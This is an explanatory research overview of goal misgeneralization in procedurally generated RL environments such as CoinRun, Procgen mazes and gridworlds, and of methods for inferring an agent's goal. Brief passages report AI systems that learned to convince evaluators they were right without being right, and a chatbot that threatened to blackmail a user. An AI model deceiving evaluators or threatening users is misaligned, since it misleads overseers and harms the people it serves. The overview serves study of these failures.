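# Procedurally Generated Environments as Testbeds for Goal Misgeneralization and Oversight

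## Background: generated environments and misgeneralized goals

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training rewarded the right one. Researchers study it in small video games and grids with program-generated levels because they can control exactly which goals earn the same reward during training. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments,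 still uses this example to explain how an AI system can acquire a goal that its developers never intended.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

The CoinRun agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided only by a numerical reward. At each time step, the game has a state, which includes the character's position and speed and the locations of enemies and pits. The agent gets an observation of that state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is zero most of the time in these games. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that takes a small color image of the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move. An episode is one run through a level, from the start until success, death or a time limit.

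Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so dawdling costs a little. The discount also limits how far ahead a reward can make itself felt. An optimal CoinRun player needs between 50 and 500 steps per level, and the game's designers therefore trained with 0.999. At that setting a coin 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would keep less than 1%.

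The usual algorithm for these games is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It trains an actor and a critic side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there on, and PPO uses those estimates to judge single actions:

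$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic estimates the value at 6 just before a jump over a pit and at 7 just after the landing. The jump earned no reward, but $\delta_t$ is about 1, so the algorithm makes that jump more likely next time. (In practice, PPO combines such differences over many steps into one estimate, the advantage.) This is how moves in the middle of a game get credit when the only reward comes at the end. It also means that if the critic's value estimates are wrong, the actor can learn the wrong behavior.

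PPO trains on each batch of play several times, which can wreck the policy without some limit on how much it changes. The "proximal" in PPO's name refers to this limit. The algorithm compares the new probability of an action with the old one and gives no credit for pushing their ratio outside a range, say 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy jumped with probability 0.10, raising the probability of a good jump past 0.12 earns no more credit in that round. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit.

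In this setup, training uses reward to adjust the network's weights, and the trained policy then runs without it. The agent that ran past the moved coin did what earlier rewards had trained it to do, and it had received all of those rewards at the right-hand end of the level.

### Why the levels came to be generated

For years the standard test of such agents was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games in which an agent was trained and scored on the same game. Because the agent saw nearly identical screens over and over, it could do well by memorizing a sequence of moves, and its score could not distinguish memorization from more general skill.

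Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to expose this. A level generator, the program that produces the levels, takes a number called a seed and turns it into one concrete level, with its own platforms, pits, saws and enemies. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and collecting the coin is the only thing that pays. Since there are $2^{32}$ seeds, the experimenters could train an agent on a fixed set of levels and then test it on others from the same generator. A gap between the two scores measures overfitting, which is learning that fits the training levels and nothing else. These are their results for the better of two network designs, as the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs:

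| Training levels | Training levels solved | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

An agent trained on 100 levels failed a third of new ones. Generalization was worse in a companion maze game, where agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those levels but only 87.5% of unseen ones.

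A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. According to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed 500 to 1,000 training levels in every game before they could generalize to new ones, and as many as 10,000 to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new levels. In many of the games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves. When a network learns from labeled data, a larger training set usually lowers training performance. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum, in which a wide range of levels includes easy ones that teach the agent skills it can use on the hard ones.

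They also deliberately imitated the old Atari arrangement. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels and moved on only when they had finished the current one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the experimenters shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that carried over.

These are historical results, and neither benchmark was meant to study goals. But CoinRun became useful for that purpose because its score does not distinguish an agent that looks for coins from one that runs right and ignores them. The training levels and the unseen levels came from the same generator, and the coin was always at the far right, so either agent could score 97.8. More levels of the same kind would not help, since the agent met about two million different levels in the largest condition and all of them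 were consistent with both explanations.

### Three families of environment

Procgen-style games are the family closest to ordinary video games. All 16 take a 64-by-64 color image as input and allow 15 possible actions, so an experimenter can move from one to another without rebuilding the agent. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in a labyrinth that ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. In Heist, the player collects colored keys to open the locks in front of a gem. Safety researchers have mostly adapted the games by changing a line or two in a generator. Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. A full run on one graphics processor takes about 24 hours on the hard setting and about three on the easy one, which makes it practical to train the same agent many times with the coin in a different place each time.

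A gridworld is made of square cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. MiniGrid, an open-source library that Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert started, is a widely used collection of gridworlds. It offers rooms with walls, doors, keys, balls and a goal square, and by default the agent sees only a patch of seven by seven cells in front of it. Gridworlds are less realistic than environments shown as pixels, but they make it possible to list every goal the agent might have learned. Langosco and colleagues did this in a gridworld where every accessible square could be the goal, then calculated how well each candidate goal explained the agent's path.

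Open-ended environments vary the task as well as the map. In XLand, which DeepMind presented in 2021, a program generates both the terrain of a three-dimensional world and the players' goals. As the range of tasks widens, it becomes harder to predict which goals training will fail to distinguish, and the setting more closely resembles how developers train general-purpose systems.

### Wrong goal, missing skill or wrong reward

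An agent can fail on a new level in different ways. Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization when the agent gets little reward out of distribution, meaning on levels from a different distribution than the training levels, because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward. The definition includes "appears" because it describes only behavior, whether or not the network contains anything like a goal.

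A capability failure is incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows a capability failure and a goal misgeneralization in the same agent, which must visit colored spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, the agent learns to follow an expert bot that walks the correct route. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead swapped the expert for a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. Acting at random would have earned about 0 or 1. The competent agent did far worse, which is the main reason for treating the two failures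 separately.

Shah and colleagues' definition adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If the CoinRun agent runs to the right past a coin on a ledge it never learned to reach, the first definition could still count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. The stricter definition seems better, since an agent that cannot reach the coin gives little evidence about whether it was pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the moved coin only in accessible places.

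Reward misspecification occurs when a designer mistakenly rewards something other than what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. The systems did what the feedback rewarded. In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to distinguish this from goal misgeneralization. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward used to train it.

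CoinRun's reward function was correct, even though it never separated "get the coin" from "go right" during training. It rewards touching the coin wherever the coin is, so it would have been correct in any level the generator might have produced. The choice of training levels left the goal ambiguous. This argument depends on having a reward function that is also correct in situations not seen in training, which is a demanding requirement outside of games.

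### One maze, two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the remaining terms with a maze in which a mouse searches for cheese, usually found in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the mouse earns reward only for doing so. Going to the top-left corner is a proxy goal, because it earns the same reward on nearly all the training levels but not on levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

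When the cheese is in the top-left corner, both goals lead to the same path, so the mouse's behavior can't show which one it has learned. Training on this level also can't correct a mouse that has learned the wrong goal, because that mouse still collects full reward. If the cheese is in the bottom-right corner instead, a mouse that heads for the top left gets no reward. This is a distinguishing level, meaning one in which pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward under the intended goal. The size of the loss is the regret, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. If the cheese gives a reward of 1, is ten steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, the best return is about 0.9, which is also the regret of a mouse that stays in the wrong corner.

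Moving the cheese away from the top-left corner does not always make a level distinguishing. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, the mouse runs into it on the way and loses nothing. The definition deliberately covers only the harm that following the proxy does to the intended goal, not the reverse, because only that harm gives training a signal that pushes the policy away from the proxy.

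Such a maze is useful to experimenters because they know the intended goal exactly. It is a rule in a program that anyone can evaluate in every level, including levels the agent has never seen. Deployed systems have no comparable rule. Bengio and colleagues describe an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Nobody intended those messages, but we cannot tell from the messages alone whether the training signal somehow favored them or the model learned the wrong lesson from a sound signal. In the maze, experimenters know the answer to that question before the experiment starts. They must still infer which goal the agent actually learned. In CoinRun, the coin sat next to a wall at the end of the level, so an agent that runs right may be heading for the right-hand side or for the wall.

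## How an environment is built so that the intended goal and a proxy come apart

An experimenter first chooses a feature of the levels that could predict reward, such as the coin's location. The training generator makes that feature coincide with the intended goal, so an agent pursuing either one earns the same reward. The test generator separates the two. The reward function stays the same, and the agent is not trained on the test levels.

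Abdel Sadek and colleagues write this as a mixture of two generators. One produces tied levels, in which every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. The other produces untied levels, most of which are distinguishing. Training draws its levels from

$$\Lambda_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{tied}} + \alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{untied}}$$

and testing draws them from $\Lambda_{\text{untied}}$ alone. The number $\alpha$ is the share of untied levels in training. In the basic experiments of Langosco and colleagues it is zero.

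Those experiments use four pairs of generators, all adapted from Procgen games:

| Environment | What training ties together | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin and a direction | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random accessible place |
| Maze I | The cheese and a corner | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Maze II | A color and a shape | One yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line |
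| Keys and Chests | A means and its end | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests |

Each agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

### Direction, corner, color and means

CoinRun needed the least work, because Cobbe and colleagues' generator already put the coin at the far right, so only the test levels had to change. But moving the coin doesn't always show whether an agent is pursuing it, since the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, where an agent that ignores it will still pick it up.

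Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. The original agent missed the coin less often than a policy that cannot see coins would, so "ignores the coin" slightly overstates its behavior.

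For Maze I, Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels instead. The ordinary generator, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins cells into one connected network. The cheese can be anywhere, so the unmodified game could serve as the test. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse found its way through new mazes to that corner rather than to the cheese. A CoinRun agent could get a long way by holding down one button and jumping. Maze I rules out such a simple explanation, because the mouse often has to move left or down to reach the upper right corner, which takes real navigation skill.

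Maze II places the objects at random so that position doesn't affect the comparison. The agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where the only route to the gem ran through the red line. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent misgeneralized if the aim was to collect lines, but did well if the aim was to collect yellow things. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color in their mazes.

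Keys and Chests is a modified version of Heist. The agent picks up any key it touches, and when it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns reward. The version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built has 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests at test, so the agent can open at most three chests in either case. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so the agent does well by collecting every key and opening whatever chests it comes across. At test, there are only three chests to open, so seven of the ten keys are useless.

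The original agent routinely collected all the keys, including the useless ones, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the inventory display in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held. If the agent still gets to the last chest, the detour only delays the reward. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of a chest by about 10%. An agent that never leaves the inventory display loses the chest completely.

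The proxy and the intended goal are also less closely linked here than in CoinRun. An agent that collected keys and never touched a chest would have earned nothing in training, so the proxy cannot simply be "collect keys". Langosco and colleagues describe it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reason they give for the agent learning this is that it succeeds more often at collecting keys than at opening chests.

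### Two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

Langosco and colleagues propose two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that also work in new levels.
2. There must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it at test.

Without enough diversity in its training levels, an agent overfits, like the CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels. Such an agent often fails in new levels regardless of where the coin is, so its failures reveal little about its goal. The environment also needs a proxy, because if an agent earned high reward in training, any goal that explains its behavior must have correlated with reward on those levels.

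Even when both conditions hold, an agent could still learn to go for the coin. Conditions on the levels can show that a wrong goal is possible, but they can't guarantee that the agent will learn it. In Maze II, for example, suppose that one designer wants the agent to go for lines, another wants it to go for yellow things, and both use the same generators. The levels and the trained agent are identical, and both conditions hold for both designers, since color and shape go together in training and separate at test. Yet the agent has misgeneralized for only one designer.

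Whether an agent learns the intended goal or a proxy depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for the number of their descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Shah and colleagues add that the random initial weights can also affect which solution training finds.

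Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost any real task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many things that correlate with success. This is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it also makes the conditions of little use for predicting which systems will fail.

### When time or success breaks the tie

In the Procgen experiments, a researcher edits a generator to break the tie. Shah and colleagues built two gridworlds where nobody has to.

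Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision has no penalty and destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

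One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes and was then tested on 200-step episodes. The same program generated the rules and starting positions for both. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, but later the agent has often destroyed them all. Shields are then useless, yet these agents kept collecting them and got fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included the monster-free phase, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps and picked up shields at about the rate of a random policy once the monsters were gone.

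Each of the 25-step agents trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving, so the agents were not undertrained. They still ate some apples, so they had not learned the proxy in its pure form either. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the training experience, from "shields only when there are monsters" to "shields always", and place these agents somewhere in between, which a yes-or-no test for the intended goal would not show.

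Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase at all. The agent earns +1 for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid, and it learns continuously, without episodes or resets. The grid holds at most ten trees. When there are $n$ trees left and $n$ is below ten, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

This is about 0.29 with nine trees and about 0.09 with one, but only one in a million with none. Cutting down the last tree therefore does far more harm than cutting down any other.

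At first the agent acts randomly and rarely chops anything, so the grid stays nearly full and getting better at chopping always brings more reward. The agent then becomes good enough to clear the grid, and does so in most of the 256 copies running in parallel. After that, it gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to chop when there are seven or more trees and to leave them mostly alone when there are six or fewer. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered.

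They classify the early agent's goal as "chop trees as fast as possible" rather than the intended "chop trees sustainably". This seems less clear-cut than their other cases. An agent that has nearly always seen a full grid has had little chance to learn how regrowth works, so one could also call its mistake ignorance about the environment. But the example does show that an agent can leave its training distribution just by getting better at its task, even if the generator stays fixed.

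### Are the failures built in?

An obvious objection to the Procgen experiments is that the experimenters removed the information that would separate getting the coin from going right, then reported that the agent had learned the wrong goal. If no training level distinguishes the two goals, an agent pursuing either one receives exactly the same reward.

Langosco and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the missing information makes misgeneralization "unavoidable" in CoinRun and the mazes if the inductive biases do not match the intended behavior. Shah and colleagues say that they deliberately designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how likely such failures are in practice. The objection is right about frequency, because nobody can estimate how often goal misgeneralization occurs by counting demonstrations built to produce it.

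This construction makes the goal ambiguous in training, but it does not determine which goal the agent will learn. An agent that went for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of failure across several random seeds in each environment, which is evidence about the biases of these networks as well as about the levels.

The construction doesn't guarantee competence, since an agent could flounder in an unfamiliar arrangement, and a lot of earlier work on generalization focused on such failures. These agents, however, kept dodging obstacles and solving mazes. Brown and Young tested this kind of coherence on a larger scale, with 108 agents that had learned to reach one or two particular objects. They offered the agents pairs of objects, mostly in combinations not seen in training, and gave each object a single score for each agent.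 The scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, which no ranking could do if the agents chose erratically.

Some of the failures happened without a perfect tie between the goal and the proxy. In Monster Gridworld, apples earned reward during training and shields never did, but this difference had too little effect on the score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that misgeneralization can persist even when a small share of training levels distinguish the goal from the proxy. In Maze I, the mouse still used the corner as a proxy when training placed the cheese randomly in a small region around that corner. The tie in CoinRun was already in the game that Cobbe and colleagues built to measure overfitting, so no safety researcher designed it.

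Researchers who work with language models now face the same objection. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that learn to answer questions that carry one label and refuse identical questions that carry another. They defend these models as existence proofs that may not resemble natural failures. The Procgen results are somewhat stronger evidence, because Barzdukas and colleagues first taught their models the bad behavior from scripted examples, whereas the CoinRun agent had no examples of running past a coin to imitate.

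If the problem is missing information, supplying it should help, and Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a single human choice. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at one image for each and picked the coin. After further training on that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent.

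## How behaviour shows which goal an agent has learned

The simplest way to find out what an agent pursues is to count where it ends up. Langosco and colleagues did this for a series of CoinRun agents. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end but missed the coin. They measured capability failures on training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels with the coin in a random place, so the two rates are not shares of the same total.

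An agent can hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out a baseline for the counts: how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. An agent that misses the coin as often as this baseline shows no sign of pursuing it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than the baseline.

The test by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much a baseline matters. Their trained agent got the moved coin less than 4 percentage points more often than a script that pressed buttons at random. If an agent that pursued the coin always reached it, the trained agent's score would match that of an agent that pursued the coin in only about 8% of levels and did no better than the script in the rest.

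Counts can also rank several candidate goals, as in the Elo scores that Brown and Young computed for objects. In CoinRun, however, counts show only that the agent mostly isn't pursuing the coin, and don't identify what it is pursuing.

### Going right or going to the wall

In training, the coin was next to the end wall, so an agent would have behaved the same way whether it had learned to get the coin, reach the wall or go right. If the agent ignores the coin after it is moved, that rules out the first goal but not the other two.

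To test whether the agent had learned to "go right" or "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall every time it got there (n = 114), so the true rate of stopping is probably below about 3%. "Go right" therefore explains the behaviour better than "go to the wall".

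The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned something different from what the agent's behaviour showed. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin (n = 950). The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept walking past that point.

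The actor and critic learned different proxies even though the actor learns from the critic and the two share the layers that process the image. When the agent passes through the wall, the critic's estimate falls, so $\delta_t$ is negative and PPO would make that move less likely. But the agent could never make that move in training, when the wall was solid and touching the coin ended the episode. Moving right brought the agent closer to the wall, so a critic that valued the wall could train an actor to go right. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic, and describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

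It is a mistake to infer an agent's goal from its critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue something else even if the critic had learned the correct values.

The agent's behaviour at the permeable wall also doesn't show whether it has the goal of getting as far right as possible or a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. Both would take it through the wall.

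### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether a system is better described by a rule from inputs to outputs, which makes it a device, or by a goal, which makes it an agent. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

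Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of positions and moves that an observer sees. Its probability under each kind of description is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

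The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the right-hand sum over possible devices $d$. Each is a mixture, or weighted average, and the weights $\eta$ are priors, which express how plausible each goal or device was before anyone watched. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test levels and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The observer can then work out which goal the agent probably has:

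$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

This posterior favors goals that were plausible to begin with and that predict what the agent did.

Devices don't always win, even though some rule can imitate almost any path, because the mixture has to spread its weight over all possible devices. The gridworld of Orseau and colleagues allows $4^{24}$ different deterministic devices, or about 280 trillion. For example, the first time the system faces a wall after moving up, the device mixture gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4. If the system turns left, the probability of turning left in the same situation rises to 2/5. The mixture has to learn each reaction separately, whereas a goal predicts moves even in situations that the observer has never seen. The calculation also averages over all possible error rates, so a system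 can count as an agent even if its goal doesn't predict every move.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using scripted paths for which they already knew the right answer. They reported negative log likelihoods, where a smaller number means a better prediction. The odds in the last column follow from these numbers if agents and devices start out equally likely:

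| Scripted behavior | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Odds of agent to device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 |

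In the top row, the odds are $e^{-5.7}/e^{-20.8} = e^{15.1}$, or about 3.6 million to 1 in favor of an agent. For the capability failure, they are $e^{-72}/e^{-69} = e^{-3}$, or about 1 to 20, so the probability of an agent is 4.7%. Rounding can explain why the published figure is 6.7%, since that is the result if the exponents differ by 2.63 instead of 3.

The definition sorts all four cases correctly, but by a much smaller margin for the capability failure than for the others. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log likelihood of $50 \ln 4$, about 69, so the device mixture predicted the wandering about as well as random guessing would. "Device" in that row means only that goals explained the path even worse, not that anyone found a mechanism behind it.

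The agent that goes to the wrong place and the one that goes to the right place both correctly count as agents. They differ in test reward, and the posterior over goals can show where the misgeneralizing agent was heading.

### Where the definition runs into trouble

The choice of priors can change whether a system counts as an agent or a device. In one path that Orseau and colleagues tested, a triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. The device mixture scored 64.5, and the mixture with the lower score determines the classification. The agent mixture scored 92.1 if agents had to keep one goal throughout, which makes the triangle a device, but 30.3 if they could change goals, which makes it an agent.

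The same path shows how behaviour can be consistent with several goals. For part of the way, the triangle was clearly not heading for the magenta balloon, but its moves fitted the other balloons about equally well. Its final target became clear only after the triangle had passed the entrance to a corridor.

The calculation also quickly becomes impractical because it requires the best policy for every candidate goal. Finding these policies is easy when the goals are squares on a small grid, but infeasible when they could be anything visible on a screen. Langosco and colleagues mention that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ can also be obtained by training an agent on each candidate reward and observing its behaviour. Their Procgen agents took about 30 hours each to train, so even a hundred candidate goals would take about 3,000 hours.

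They did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun, so calling that agent goal-directed rests on informal judgment. That judgment is less secure than it is for the maze agent, which could not have succeeded by just pressing right and jumping. Orseau and colleagues describe a similar case with a triangle that follows walls. The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explained its behaviour better than a goal of avoiding walls, though it looked as if it had that goal.

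### Goal-directedness by degrees

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a goal with utility function $U$, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

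Here $\pi$ is the observed policy, $|A|$ is the number of available actions and $\pi_\beta$ is a model of an imperfect agent that pursues $U$. A larger $\beta$ means the modelled agent makes fewer mistakes, and the formula uses the $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ best predicts $\pi$.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability for the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A model that gives each side a probability of 0.5 averages $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its moves are just as predictable and $\beta$ can be negative.

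MEG can also search a family of goals for the one that best predicts an agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld with a cliff, widening the rewarded area from one square to four. An optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the target is bigger, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal narrower than the true one predicted its behaviour better. An agent can therefore earn full reward and still appear to pursue a proxy narrower than the goal the designer rewarded.

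The MEG score depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Any policy that always makes the same move in the same situation looks perfectly goal-directed if its "goal" can be defined as its own actions, and researchers can miss a goal that depends on something they didn't think to measure. MEG also describes behavior only in the situations tested. On the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would get the same score. Even with a more refined measure, researchers still need levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

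### How far better test levels can help

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the answer is ambiguous. Some reward functions differ only in their units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what an optimal agent does, so this ambiguity is harmless. Others would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one the observer used. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and it is the kind that matters for goal misgeneralization.

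In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may be rewarding too and the agent collects it when it is on the way. The agent's behaviour in a maze with different walls shows that y is also rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so an observer can infer roughly how the two rewards compare.

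Amin and Singh proved that if an experimenter can freely decide where each action leads, the number of such environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, for $d$ states and an error of at most $\epsilon$. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, which halves the list of candidates for the best state each time. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

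Experimenters usually can't change an environment however they like, so Amin and Singh tested an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error in the estimated rewards was 0.27. The error was at least 0.97 with random mazes and above 5 with a single maze. Watching an agent in many randomly generated levels is therefore an inefficient way to learn its goal.

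*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the strong assumptions behind these results: the agent sees everything, maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. A trained network may be bad at an unfamiliar maze, and a method that assumes perfect play would attribute its mistakes to its preferences.

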